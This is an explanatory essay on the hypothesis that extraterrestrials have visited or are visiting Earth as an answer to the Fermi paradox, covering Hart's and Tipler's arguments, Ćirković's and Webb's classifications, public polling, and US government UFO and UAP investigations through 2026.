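# "They are already here": alien visitation and ancient astronauts as an answer to the Fermi paradox

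## What does "they are already here" claim, and how would it answer Fermi?

If extraterrestrial civilizations exist, we would expect them to have spread across the Galaxy by now, or at least to have shown themselves, yet there is no accepted sign of one. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "where is everybody?" at a lunch in 1950. Most proposed answers grant that nobody has come and try to explain why. Perhaps there is nobody out there, or the distances are too great.

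People who answer the Fermi paradox with "they are already here" hold that extraterrestrials are on or near Earth now, or came at some time in the past, and that science has missed or misread the evidence. If they are right about the present, there is no paradox, because extraterrestrials have reached Earth as expected. A past visit is a more complicated case. Few astronomers accept any of this, but a large share of the public does.

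### The lunch at Los Alamos

The idea that aliens are visiting Earth came up before Fermi asked his question, but he and his companions treated it as a joke. Eric Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* (1985) reproduces letters from Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, the three physicists who were with Fermi that day at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Konopinski remembered joining the others on the walk to lunch while they were discussing the evidence for flying saucers. It reminded him of a recent *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men carried New York's missing trash cans into a saucer. Fermi remarked that this was a very reasonable theory, since it explained both the saucer reports and the missing cans. Teller had a vague memory of somebody making "the obvious statement that the flying saucers are not real".

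Fermi asked the question later, at the table. Teller was firm that Fermi did not connect it to what they were discussing by then, but everybody understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. York, who remembered more than the others, said that Fermi estimated how common Earth-like planets are, how often life and then intelligence appears on them, and how long high technology lasts, and concluded that "we ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". York had a hazier memory of Fermi suggesting why no visit had happened. Interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the trouble, or civilizations might die too soon.

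Robert Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, takes these letters as proof that the name is wrong. Fermi doubted that anyone could travel between the stars, not that extraterrestrials exist. The phrase "Fermi's paradox" did not appear in print until 1977. Gray is probably right, but the name is still used.

### The paradox as an argument

The argument that people now attach to Fermi's name first appeared, as Gray points out, in Michael Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). (*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) gives David Viewing, who also published in 1975, the credit for first making the paradox explicit.) Stripped down, it has four premises:

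- Technological civilizations have arisen elsewhere in the Galaxy.
- Some of them can cross the Galaxy, and would.
- They have had enough time to do it.
- None of them are here.

The first three claims imply that somebody should be here, so at least one of the four must be false. Hart, an astronomer, rejected the claim that other civilizations exist, while those who say "they are already here" reject the claim that none are here. They still need much of Hart's argument to be true, because aliens can only have come here if other civilizations exist and interstellar travel works. Anyone who shares Fermi's doubts about travel therefore has a reason to reject both Hart's conclusion and alien visitation.

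Hart calculated that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need roughly nine times its own weight in fuel, which he called modest. At that speed, a ship of mass M has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 Mc², where c is the speed of light. Fusing a mass F of hydrogen releases about 0.007 Fc², so if the engine turns a third of that into motion, F comes to 2.14 M. The total is higher because the ship must also carry the fuel for slowing down and accelerate that fuel at the start.

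He then imagined humans settling the hundred nearest stars, with each colony sending out its own expeditions. If nobody paused between trips, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double the time.

Other assumptions give longer times. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Milan Ćirković (2009) calls the time a civilization would need to spread across the Galaxy the Fermi–Hart timescale, and puts it at one million to one hundred million years. Earth is 4.46 billion years old, long enough for a civilization to have spread across the Galaxy about 45 times at the slow end of that range and about 4,500 times at the fast end. Ćirković also cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet is 1.9 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.7 billion. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* puts the average head start of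 other civilizations at 2.5 billion years, assuming that life is common and that technology takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here.

Gray objects that the argument rests on a series of guesses. It assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy fills up quickly, that Earth is among the worlds that get settled, and that the settlement lasts for many millions of years. Any of these could be false, which is a fair objection to treating the argument as proof that nobody exists. But the two timescales are so far apart that the problem would remain even if the estimated speed of expansion were off by a factor of ten.

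### Fact A and Hart's four kinds of explanation

Hart called the observation Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He allowed that there may have been visitors in the past, as long as none stayed to settle. He then sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four kinds.

- Physical explanations: space travel is too difficult. The fuel budget was part of Hart's reply, along with the idea of ships on which several generations live and die during the voyage.
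- Sociological explanations: they could come but choose not to. Hart replied that such a choice has to hold for every civilization at every moment of its history. Beings on a planet of Vega who cared only for contemplation in 600,000 BC might have lost interest in it a thousand years later.
- Temporal explanations: they are on their way. Hart took two million years as a generous allowance for crossing the Galaxy, and the Galaxy is about 5,000 such periods old. Nobody would have set out in all that time, and then two species would have to reach the starting line within a single period of each other.
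- Visitors did come to Earth, though people do not observe them here at present.

Both versions of "they are already here" fall under this last heading, but Hart treated them differently. He argued against past visits at some length, mainly from their timing. He gave three sentences to the idea that extraterrestrials are still here, which he called the UFO Hypothesis. He wrote that it was "not really an explanation of Fact A, but rather a denial of it", and he saw no need to give his own reasons for rejecting it because very few astronomers believed it.

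This is logically correct, but it is a thin defence of Fact A, the one observation on which Hart's entire argument depends. It was enough for an astronomy journal in 1975, but nothing in the paper would persuade a reader who doubts Fact A.

### Tipler's conditional

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument by replacing colonists with machines. He restated it in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007). In his scenario, a civilization builds a computer with human-level intelligence that can copy itself, and launches it on a rocket. Present rockets would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. There the probe would mine asteroids, build several more probes and send them to further stars, where they would do the same. Tipler estimates that every star system in the Galaxy would have a probe within 100 million years, or within a few million if the probes travel at a tenth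 of the speed of light. (His 1980 figure, which Gray quotes, was under 300 million.) The senders need to build only the first probe. Tipler thinks almost any motive would be enough to launch it, and only one civilization has to do so.

Tipler argues that if extraterrestrial intelligent beings existed, they would be here. He observes that they aren't, and concludes that there is no other intelligence in our Galaxy or its near neighbours.

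But the conditional can be run in the other direction too. Somebody who is already confident that other civilizations exist, and who finds Tipler's engineering sound, ought to conclude that their probes have arrived. In terms of probability:

P(they are here) = P(they exist) × P(they are here, if they exist)

Tipler argues that the last factor is close to one. If it is 0.9, and there is a 50 percent chance that extraterrestrial civilizations exist, then the chance of visitors is 45 percent before considering any evidence from Earth. This result is awkward for astronomers who expect a crowded Galaxy but consider a visit absurd.

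If people look around and find nothing, how far the 45 percent figure falls depends on how easily they could have missed a visitor. If they would overlook one only one time in a hundred, the figure falls to under 1 percent. If they would overlook one nine times in ten, it falls only to about 42 percent. These numbers are made up, but the large difference between the results doesn't depend on the exact values. Tipler writes that extraterrestrials are "not obviously present on our planet, or in our solar system", and his argument depends heavily on the word "obviously". Gray points out that two hundred years ago, people could have said "they are not here" about dinosaurs.

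Viewing started from much the same assumptions as Hart and concluded that extraterrestrials might well exist and that people should search for their probes as well as their signals. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) assumes that extraterrestrials have discovered Earth and looks for ways to reconcile that with the paradox.

Tipler's scenario makes it less surprising if something has reached the Solar System, but none of this shows that any particular light in the sky was an alien craft. A dead probe that has sat among the asteroids for a billion years would fit the scenario at least as well as a craft over a town last week.

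### Here now, or here once

The claim about the present, known as the extraterrestrial hypothesis, is that some UFOs are craft or devices from other worlds. A UFO, or unidentified flying object, is something a witness saw or a sensor recorded that nobody has identified. Officials now prefer UAP, for "unidentified anomalous phenomenon". Neither term implies a spacecraft. The modern wave of reports began in June 1947, when the private pilot Kenneth Arnold described nine fast, shining objects near Mount Rainier in Washington State, and newspapers coined the phrase "flying saucer". The lunch at Los Alamos took place three years later.

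The claim about the past, called paleocontact or the ancient-astronaut hypothesis, is that extraterrestrials visited Earth in prehistory or antiquity. Its supporters, of whom the Swiss writer Erich von Däniken is the best known, look for evidence in monuments, myths and ancient art.

The extraterrestrial hypothesis and paleocontact affect the paradox differently, though people often conflate them. If the extraterrestrial hypothesis is true, Fact A is false and there is no absence to explain. If paleocontact is true, Fact A can still hold, because Hart allowed for visitors who left. Past visits would satisfy the expectation York remembered, that somebody should have visited, but not Hart's expectation that somebody should have settled. A believer in ancient astronauts therefore still has to explain why the visitors went home and why nobody else settled here afterwards.

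The meaning of "here" also matters. Hart's Fact A covers Earth, while Ćirković's version of the premise covers the Solar System, so an alien device on the Moon would refute Ćirković's premise but not Fact A. Ćirković admits that believing aliens are absent from so large a volume of space is still "an act of faith".

Two similar ideas are easy to confuse with these. The zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, holds that advanced civilizations know about Earth but deliberately avoid contact and stay hidden, whereas UFO and ancient-astronaut writers think the signs are there to see. Directed panspermia, which Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed the same year, holds that someone deliberately seeded the young Earth with microbes, so the trace of the visit would be life itself rather than anything in the archaeological record.

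### How many people believe it

In YouGov's *UFOs and Space Exploration* (2025), a November survey of 1,114 US adult citizens, 19 percent said that aliens have definitely visited Earth at some time and 28 percent said that they probably have. For visits "in recent years", 15 percent said definitely and 28 percent probably, so including the whole of the past adds only about four points. In Chapman University's *Paranormal Beliefs* (2018), which had a separate question about the ancient past, 41 percent of Americans agreed that aliens visited then, and 35 percent agreed that they have come in modern times.

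Poll results on UFOs depend heavily on how the question is worded. In June 2026, CBS News (2026) offered a choice between two statements, and 51 percent chose the statement that UFO reports "might sometimes" be the result of alien spacecraft, which commits them only to a possibility. In the same poll, only 21 percent answered that contact with intelligent life from other planets has already happened. A month later, Gallup's *Americans Still Skeptical That UFOs Are Aliens* (2026) reported that 37 percent think some UFOs *have been* alien spacecraft, while 49 percent attribute all sightings to human activity or nature. Gallup's figure for belief was 33 percent in 2019 and 41 percent in 2021, so belief was no higher in 2026 than in 2021, even though the Pentagon had been releasing its UFO files since May.

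## How do Milan Ćirković and Stephen Webb class the answer, and why do they reject it?

Stephen Webb and Milan Ćirković have each written a book-length catalogue of answers to the Fermi paradox. Webb, a British physicist, collected fifty in 2002 and extended the list to seventy-five in 2015. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, covers thirty-six in *The Great Silence* (2018). Both start with the idea that extraterrestrials are already here, and both reject it. But they sort the answers by different rules, and Ćirković's rule puts people who believe in flying saucers in an unexpected group.

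### Five assumptions and four families

Ćirković argued in his 2009 paper that the age and size of the Galaxy don't by themselves clash with our failure to detect anybody. They clash only if we also hold five further beliefs:

- Realism: there is a material world, and observation usually shows it correctly.
- Naturalism: life and intelligence arise by natural processes, with no supernatural help.
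- Copernicanism: nothing is special about Earth, the Solar System, the Galaxy or us as observers.
- Gradualism: the present is the key to the past, so the processes we see today also shaped earlier ages.
- Non-exclusivity: an explanation that needs few independent causes is better than one that needs many.

A nuclear war that destroys one old civilization explains nothing about the others. For nuclear war to answer the paradox, every civilization would have to destroy itself this way, each for its own local reasons, and Ćirković counts this against the theory. In *Velika tišina* (2020), the Serbian edition of his book, he finds the same preference for a single cause in Fermi's joke about the trash cans, which explained two unrelated mysteries at once.

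Ćirković then sorts the answers by the belief each gives up. According to CERN Courier's review of *The Great Silence*, dropping realism leads to "solipsist" answers, and dropping Copernicanism leads to "rare Earth" answers. Damien Broderick (2019) lists all thirty-six hypotheses by family in his review of the book.

| Family | What it gives up | Its reply to Fermi | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
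| Solipsist | Realism | They are here | 13 |
| Rare Earth | Copernicanism | They do not exist | 5 |
| Neocatastrophic | Gradualism | Something has stopped them so far | 10 |
| Logistic | Usual assumptions about the economics of expansion | Spreading everywhere is not worth the cost | 8 |

In philosophy, solipsism is the view that you can be sure only of your own mind. Ćirković borrowed the word from a 1983 paper in which Carl Sagan and William Newman attacked Tipler's argument, but he gives it a different meaning. He uses "solipsist" for any answer in which extraterrestrials are or have been near us and seem absent only because our observations are limited.

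The solipsist list begins with "Fermi's Flying Saucers", the hypothesis that aliens are visiting now, and "Ancient Flying Saucers", the hypothesis that they visited in the distant past. It later includes the simulation hypothesis, that we live inside somebody's computer, and the "New Cosmogony", which Ćirković takes from the novelist Stanisław Lem. In Lem's version, civilizations billions of years old have changed the universe so deeply that we mistake their work for the laws of physics.

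### Ćirković's reasons

In the 2009 paper, Ćirković arranges the solipsist answers roughly from less to more viable, starting with UFOs. He then lists special creation, the zoo hypothesis, directed panspermia, the planetarium hypothesis (a powerful civilization maintains the night sky as an illusion for us) and the simulation hypothesis.

His case against UFOs there is even shorter than Hart's three sentences. He says that people who believe in UFOs have no problem with the paradox, but "the weight of evidence obviously tells otherwise." He cites a 1972 book by the astronomer J. Allen Hynek as an example of the belief but discusses none of its cases.

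Ćirković writes in the book that Fermi and his companions were right to dismiss flying saucers, and that we can be surer of this than they were. He also argues that nobody has come, because a visit to Earth would be very hard to hide or overlook. He presents this as a plausible guess, and it is a good one for some kinds of visitor, such as settlers, but a car-sized probe somewhere in the asteroid belt would be very easy to miss.

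Jason Wright (2018), in his review *Milan M. Ćirković: The Great Silence*, makes a similar objection on a larger scale. Ćirković thinks it "hardly feasible" that the Galaxy could be full of technology without our noticing. Wright, an astronomer who works on searches for such technology, finds this puzzling. He argues that radio astronomers have hardly begun to look and that the Galaxy may not be silent at all. His point is about distant stars. People have examined Earth's surface far more closely than those stars, and the rest of the Solar System to a degree somewhere in between.

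Ćirković needs the observation that no visitors are here more than most people do, because he can't dismiss visitors as absurd in advance. He calls himself an optimist about intelligent life elsewhere in the Galaxy, and he sees no reason why interstellar travel should be impossible. Given these beliefs, Tipler's conditional makes visitors likely before anybody has looked. He can make them less likely by supposing, as the neocatastrophic answers do, that something has held everybody back until recently. Otherwise his case against visitors depends entirely on the observation.

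Ćirković also objects to solipsist answers in general, because most are impossible to test, or testable only over enormous distances and times, and because they violate the realism on which practically all of science rests. Even if the Fermi paradox is peculiar enough to justify a drastic step, he argues, we could take a smaller one by giving up Copernicanism or gradualism instead. He calls the solipsist answers "a council of despair", to consult only once everything else has failed.

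Ćirković treats these hypotheses as a last resort because they are hard to test. This argument hardly applies to flying saucers, because people can test the claim that a particular object was an alien craft, and often have. The simulation hypothesis, at the favoured end of his list, is far harder to test. So he rejects most of the family as untestable and the saucers as false. He still thinks scientists should discuss them, because ignoring such ideas would "give the quacks too much power".

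### Does a UFO believer reject realism?

People who believe that aliens have visited Earth probably don't doubt that there is a material world and that we mostly see it correctly, or at least they don't usually. Somebody who thinks that Kenneth Arnold saw nine alien craft in 1947 is trusting Arnold's eyes, while the sceptic says that appearances misled him. Believers may trust witnesses and radar operators far too much, but that is a mistake about how reliable certain observations are, and a person can make it without doubting the material world or our general ability to see it.

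William Lane (2025) argues this way in defending the extraterrestrial hypothesis in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*. He proposes that a hypothesis is rational if it contradicts no well-established fact or theory, is not highly improbable for other reasons, and explains evidence that otherwise has no explanation. He thinks the extraterrestrial hypothesis passes, and that investigators should weigh it against the alternatives when the evidence in a particular case warrants it. One can doubt that the evidence in any case does, but his argument is an ordinary scientific one, and accepting it doesn't require doubting the external world.

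Ćirković's own formula supports the same conclusion. It lists the absence of detected civilizations as one ingredient of the paradox and the five assumptions as others, so a UFO believer can deny the absence and keep all five. Ćirković avoids this by treating the absence as a consequence of realism. I don't see how it could be, since realism is a reason to trust our observations in general and doesn't establish which observations people have made.

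Broderick sums up the book's realism as the view that "airports and quarks are real, unicorns and UFOs aren't". If realism means that, flying saucers violate it by definition, so classing them as a violation gives us no reason to disbelieve in them.

The label "solipsist" suits conspiracy theories better. Ćirković's example of an "extreme and ludicrous" anti-realist view is that some humans are in contact with the visitors and conspiring with them. On that view the public record is systematically misleading, so the lack of aliens in it is little evidence that they aren't here. Even then, the label fits imperfectly, because the believer distrusts governments more than perception. A Goodreads reviewer of the book also thought "solipsist" an odd name for the claim that UFO sightings are genuine.

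An undiscovered probe fits the solipsist class even less well. If there is one on the Moon and nobody has photographed the right crater closely enough, the limits of our observations explain its apparent absence, which makes it a solipsist answer by Ćirković's definition. But nobody has to change their picture of reality to accept this, because the crater just needs a better photograph. In 2009 Ćirković mentioned searches for alien artefacts in a footnote and set them aside.

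The charge of abandoning realism is serious because, if it were fair, scientists could reject the extraterrestrial hypothesis without examining any reported cases.

### An examination that nobody can pass

In 2020 three reviewers of *The Great Silence* objected more broadly that no plausible answer can satisfy all of Ćirković's requirements. They reached this conclusion after reconstructing the argument behind the paradox and going through the hypotheses, and they took it as a sign that he needs different standards.

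Their conclusion follows almost from logic alone. If five beliefs, together with the astronomical facts and the absence of aliens, produce a contradiction, then anyone who accepts the facts and the absence has to give up one of the five. It would be unfair to mark an answer down only for doing so, since every rival answer does the same. Ćirković had conceded in 2009 that nobody had found a solution that met all his requirements.

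He replies that some of the beliefs are harder to give up than others. Geologists have already abandoned strict gradualism, for instance, while no science could do without realism. I think that's a reasonable way to compare answers, but the results depend on how he ranks the beliefs. Broderick calls his grades, which run from A to F, "rather subjective". Nine hypotheses fail, and the best mark, an A-minus, goes to the "Gaian Window", on which very few Earth-like planets develop the stable feedback between life and environment that complex life needs.

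If we count violations without weighing them, both flying-saucer hypotheses do surprisingly well in the reviewers' table, violating only realism. The zoo hypothesis violates realism, and also non-exclusivity because every civilization has to respect the ban on contact. Nuclear self-destruction violates gradualism and non-exclusivity. Flying saucers satisfy non-exclusivity because a single civilization is enough to put a visitor on Earth, whatever the others do.

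### Where are all the others?

That same advantage is a weakness against a stronger form of the paradox. Ćirković distinguishes three versions. The "proto" version concerns the absence of extraterrestrials from Earth, and the weak version their absence from the Solar System. The strong version concerns the absence of any visible trace of them anywhere, such as a radio signal or a giant engineering project around another star.

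Alien visitors would settle the first two versions but not the strong one because, as CERN Courier reports Ćirković's view, we would still have to work out where all the others are. Wright compares this to Olbers' paradox in astronomy. If the universe were infinitely old and full of stars, we would see a star in every direction and the night sky would be bright. Finding one more star does not explain why it is dark. Ćirković expects civilizations to be about as conspicuous as that missing starlight, so finding one, even in orbit around Earth, would not explain why we don't see the rest.

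He is right about the logic, but I think he underrates how much we would learn from a visitor. Its arrival would prove that at least one civilization can cross interstellar space without being conspicuous in our sky. That would be our first evidence of how such civilizations behave, and it would make it much easier to believe that others are out there and equally inconspicuous, though it wouldn't explain why all of them are.

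### Webb's ten ways of being here

Webb sorts answers into three groups: aliens are or were here, they exist but we haven't heard from them, or we are alone. Readers don't need any philosophy to use this scheme. An undiscovered alien probe clearly belongs in the first group, because Webb takes "here" to mean the whole Solar System, and for two of his answers the whole universe.

Webb's chapter "They Are (or Were) Here" contains ten solutions, which vary a great deal in seriousness. He begins with a joke that the physicist Philip Morrison started at Los Alamos a few years before Fermi's lunch. In the joke, Martians had been living on Earth for centuries and called themselves Hungarians, which explained their strange language and the intelligence of John von Neumann and Edward Teller. Webb then turns to claims made in earnest. David Icke, a former sports presenter, holds that lizard-people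 control leading politicians, and Paul Hellyer, a former Canadian defence minister, testified in 2013 that two members of the Obama administration were aliens. Webb calls these crackpot ideas. UFOs are his fourth solution and traces of past visits his fifth. Later ones include the zoo hypothesis, the planetarium hypothesis and the existence of God.

Webb includes the crackpot ideas partly because so many people accept them. He suspects that more of the public would choose UFOs than any other answer in his book, but he doesn't count popularity as evidence. In his view, scientists should provisionally accept a hypothesis if it explains many facts with few assumptions, survives hard criticism and doesn't conflict with what they already know. He says a piece of advanced equipment, an unknown alloy or a sample of alien tissue would prove the case for flying saucers. Instead there are stories of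 cover-ups and a hoax film of an alien autopsy.

He applies the rule about few assumptions to crop circles. Some enthusiasts argued that the patterns were too intricate for wind or rain, so flying saucers must have made them. One of their experts said that nobody could fake a seven-pointed design. In 2000 Matthew Williams made one in a wheat field over three nights, with planks, bamboo poles and a torch, and a court fined him £100 for the damage. The enthusiasts were right that the weather hadn't made the patterns, but they had overlooked the possibility that people had.

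Webb has seen a UFO himself. As a child playing football in the street, he and a friend saw a white disc about the size of the full moon, which hovered and then shot away. He remembers it going left and his friend remembers it going right. He has no idea what it was, and he leaves it there. To call it a flying saucer would be to identify it, and he has no grounds for doing that. (He takes the same view of the few reports that stay unexplained every year.)

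### Six meteorites on one roof

The most instructive of the ten, and one of the silliest, comes from Radivoje Lajic, a man in northern Bosnia who told newspapers that meteorites had hit his house six times and that extraterrestrials were targeting him. Webb found the story in a respectable popular book on materials science, whose author seemed to think aliens were a more plausible explanation than coincidence. Webb gives the figures needed to work out how likely the coincidence is, but leaves the calculation to the reader.

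The roof covers about 10 square metres, and Earth's surface about 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Webb guesses that 100,000 meteorites wider than five centimetres reach the ground each year. If they fall at random, the expected number of hits on this roof is

(10 / 5 × 10¹⁴) × 100,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year,

or one hit every 500 million years. Allow Lajic ten years, and the chance of six independent hits is about 1 in 10⁴⁹. Perhaps it is unfair to pick his house after the event, when it could have happened to anybody. But with a billion houses of the same size, the chance that it happens to any of them is still only about 1 in 10⁴⁰.

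So it wasn't chance. But it doesn't follow that it was aliens, because there is a third possibility, which is that the story is false. The comparison that matters is

P(false story | report) / P(aliens | report) = [P(report | false story) / P(report | aliens)] × [P(false story) / P(aliens)].

A newspaper report is about what we would expect either way, so the first ratio on the right makes little difference. The comparison depends almost entirely on the second, and newspapers often print false stories. The tiny probability of six chance hits doesn't appear in the comparison.

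Webb also looked into where the story came from. One of the early reports may have first appeared on April Fools' Day. In later versions, Lajic went from "saying" that aliens were targeting him to "insisting" on it. A similar change occurred in a test by the comedian Dave Gorman, who stained a T-shirt with fabric conditioner and sent the newspaper *Metro* a picture of the "face of Jesus". *Metro* printed it, and other outlets copied it within hours. The copies described a student who had joked about the likeness as convinced of it.

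The same calculation applies to UFO reports. Even if an investigator proves that a light was not Venus, an aircraft or a balloon, the chance that it was an alien craft still depends on how often witnesses, instruments and newspapers are wrong in ways nobody thought to check.

### Which catalogue is better?

In 2005, Ćirković reviewed the first edition of Webb's book, *If The Universe Is Teeming With Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?* He praised its range but wanted a table of pros and cons at the end of each main chapter, because he thought readers would otherwise come away believing that many of the hypotheses were about equally credible. He called UFOs "non-viable" and complained that Webb's philosophy stopped just where a serious discussion should begin. He also noted that Webb had said nothing about 1991 VG, a small object near Earth whose unlikely orbit had led to a serious inquiry into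 whether it was artificial.

The request for a table was fair, and *The Great Silence* is largely Ćirković's attempt to supply the comparison himself. But on the question of whether aliens are here, I think Webb's looser approach works better. He asks what would count as proof and finds that what believers have offered falls short. Ćirković's scheme is good at showing what a believer in the zoo hypothesis or a simulated universe has to give up, but it is much less useful for answering someone who says that a craft landed in a particular field on a particular night, because that claim can only be answered by investigating the site.

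## Do UFO reports show that extraterrestrials are here now?

Investigators have examined thousands of UFO reports since 1947. They have traced most of the well-documented ones to objects such as aircraft, balloons, planets and satellites, and many people who believe in alien visitors accept those explanations. The dispute is over the reports that remain unexplained.

### The case for visitors

J. Allen Hynek, the astronomer whose 1972 book Ćirković cited, was the US Air Force's scientific consultant on UFOs for about twenty years. He began as a sceptic, but changed his mind because of a minority of cases in which sober witnesses described something strange at close range and he could not match it to anything ordinary. He rated reports on how strange the event was and how likely it was that the witnesses had described it correctly, and argued that scientists should study the reports that scored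 high on both. His Center for UFO Studies still attributed at least 95 percent of the reports it received to ordinary causes, and Hynek came to doubt that the rest were spacecraft.

The nuclear physicist Stanton Friedman (1995) wrote that the evidence "clearly leads to the conclusion" that some UFOs are "intelligently controlled vehicles" from outside the Solar System. Because he claims this only of some UFOs, explaining nine cases out of ten doesn't refute him.

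Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues (2005), in *Inflation-Theory Implications for Extraterrestrial Visitation*, accept Tipler's premise that extraterrestrials would be here if they existed, but take the Fermi paradox as a reason to expect visitors. They add an argument from cosmology. Inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, suggests a universe large enough to contain every kind of civilization. Civilizations that fill a galaxy have far more members than those that stay on one planet, so if we reason as though we were picked at random from all observers, we should expect to belong to a galactic civilization. They suggest that we may belong to one without knowing it.

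On this account, the visitors stay hidden because they want to learn from a species that knows nothing about them. James Deardorff, an atmospheric scientist, had called this a "leaky" embargo in the 1980s, in which the visitors avoid open contact but allow occasional sightings. The economist Robin Hanson has tried to describe which aliens would behave like this. In his story, life on Earth and life near another star came from a common source, and the other world produced a civilization first. That civilization forbids spreading across the Galaxy and has come here to make sure we obey. This would explain both why aliens are here and why the rest of the sky looks empty, but every extra condition makes the story less probable.

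The general point about the prior (the probability before looking at the reports) is sound, but the cosmological version is weaker. If a galactic civilization keeps a few billion people ignorant of its existence, they are about as atypical among all the observers in the universe as a few billion people who are alone. A high prior for alien presence also includes the probability of dead probes as well as working craft, and only working craft would be likely to produce many UFO reports.

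### What the official inquiries found

The Air Force ran three successive UFO projects. By the time the last, Project Blue Book, closed, the Air Force had counted 12,618 reports since 1947, of which 701, or 5.6 percent, remained unidentified. The percentage depends on what counts as unexplained. For 1953 to 1965, the Air Force listed about 3 percent as unidentified, while Deardorff and colleagues give about 20 percent because they include reports with too little information to judge.

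Deardorff and colleagues have a better statistic from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organization in Ohio that analysed 3,201 reports from 1947 to 1952 and rated their quality. Battelle could not identify what was seen in 38 percent of the military reports it rated excellent, against about 20 percent of those it rated poor. For civilian reports, the figures were 30 and 15 percent. Deardorff and colleagues argue that if every sighting were a mistake, the better reports should have been easier to explain.

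This is a problem for anyone who thinks the unexplained reports are all bad ones. But part of the difference probably comes from how Battelle sorted the reports. It had a separate category for insufficient information, so a vague report of a strange light could end up there, while a detailed one could be classed as an unknown. Details also give an investigator more grounds for rejecting an explanation, and if the witness got one wrong, the investigator may reject the correct explanation.

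In the late 1960s the Air Force paid the University of Colorado about $500,000 for a two-year study under the physicist Edward Condon. His report (1968) argued that further work on UFOs was not worthwhile, and the Air Force ordered the end of Blue Book in December 1969, according to DocsTeach's *Appendix I to Project Blue Book Status Report Number 8*. Yet the report left more than thirty of its roughly ninety cases unexplained. Deardorff and colleagues complain that Condon wrote the dismissive summary alone, took no part in the investigations and indicated his conclusion before anyone had properly examined the data. These are good reasons to distrust the summary, but they are not evidence that the unexplained cases were spacecraft.

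One of the thirty was a 1956 incident over the English airbases of Lakenheath and Bentwaters. Scientific American's *No E.T. Life Yet?* quotes the report's verdict that the probability of "at least one genuine UFO" appeared to be "fairly high". Since "UFO" means only that nobody identified the object, this verdict means that the investigators could not explain the event. Nobody can observe it again with better instruments.

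NASA's independent study (2023) found no reason to conclude that existing UFO reports have an extraterrestrial source. Its panel of sixteen, led by the astrophysicist David Spergel, used unclassified data and criticized it as poorly calibrated and incomplete. The study was mostly about instruments and what scientists would need to explain UFO sightings. Missing sensor data still limits investigators, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. UAP Research Faces Data Gaps as Department of War Releases Records* (2026).

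The panel also analyzed a famous Navy video called "Go Fast", in which an object seems to race low over the sea. The panel could calculate the object's height and speed only because the display gives the distance to it, along with the jet's altitude and the camera's angle. It estimated that the object was about 13,000 feet up and moving at about 40 miles per hour, which a balloon can do in a moderate wind. Most of the apparent speed came from the jet's own motion.

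Since 2022 the Pentagon has had a UAP office, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO). AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, published in July 2026, covers 319 new reports. AARO resolved 114 of them as balloons, birds, satellites, drones, aircraft, one rocket launch and one man with a jet pack. Most of the unresolved reports, 191 in all, had too little data for AARO to investigate them thoroughly or tell whether anything unusual had happened, so it archived them. It sent nine others to specialists for further analysis.

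AARO writes that none of its resolved cases indicate breakthrough technology, but a case that did involve alien technology would probably still be unresolved. It is more informative that none of the reports describing performance beyond any known machine came with technical data. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon investigating mysterious UAP event reported by the Navy near Virginia’s coast* (2026) describes a case that AARO is still investigating, in which Navy personnel reported about 100 airborne objects and two surface vessels, probably without crews. These could be a serious security problem even if they have nothing to do with aliens.

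### The files released since May 2026

In May 2026 the Pentagon began publishing UFO files in batches. The first came from several agencies and included records from the late 1940s, as ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) reported. The eighth came out on 20 November. The three most recent contain, among other things:

- 18 September: documents on a secretive military programme that studied aerospace threats, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026).
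- 23 October: documents but no videos. They include an AARO memorandum about two federal agents who reported a matte-black triangle near a secure site, and a third official who supported their account, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Department of War Publishes Seventh Batch of UAP Records* (2026) describes.
- 20 November: three videos and 40 documents. Richardson (2026), in *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*, mentions a 1952 CIA report on flying saucers and a video of an object near a Navy vessel in the Middle East. David (2026), in *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*, reproduces AARO's preliminary analysis of a 2023 radar detection over the western United States, still unresolved.

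After five batches of UAP files had been released, AARO said it had found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology in any report, although hundreds remained unresolved (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*).

Believers find cases like the black triangle persuasive because trained observers agree about them. That agreement is good evidence that something was there, but not that it came from another world. In Scientific American's *UFOs, UAPs and CRAPs*, Michael Shermer describes seeing a B-2 bomber over his house in California as it came round for another pass over a New Year's parade. It was a nearly silent black triangle that made rapid turns and looked like a hole in the sky. He might have thought it was a UFO if he had seen it over the desert at dusk.

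### Why a residue is weak evidence

Even if no alien had ever come here, investigators would still have some reports they couldn't explain, because people misjudge distances and instruments sometimes fail when they are needed. The UFO sceptic Robert Sheaffer compares these reports to murders that the police fail to solve.

In the year to May 2025, AARO's analysts used a new modelling tool to identify 238 reported objects as satellites reflecting sunlight. At least 124 of these reports were left over from earlier years and had remained unexplained only because nobody had the right tool.

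Bayes' rule shows how little a residue should change anyone's mind:

odds of visitors after = odds before × P(residue | visitors) / P(residue | no visitors)

Suppose, for illustration, that a residue of unexplained reports is 99 percent likely if alien craft are flying around and 95 percent likely if they aren't. The ratio of these likelihoods is about 1.04. Somebody who began with a 1 percent chance of visitors should move to 1.04 percent, and somebody who began at 45 percent should move to 46, which leaves their disagreement almost unchanged.

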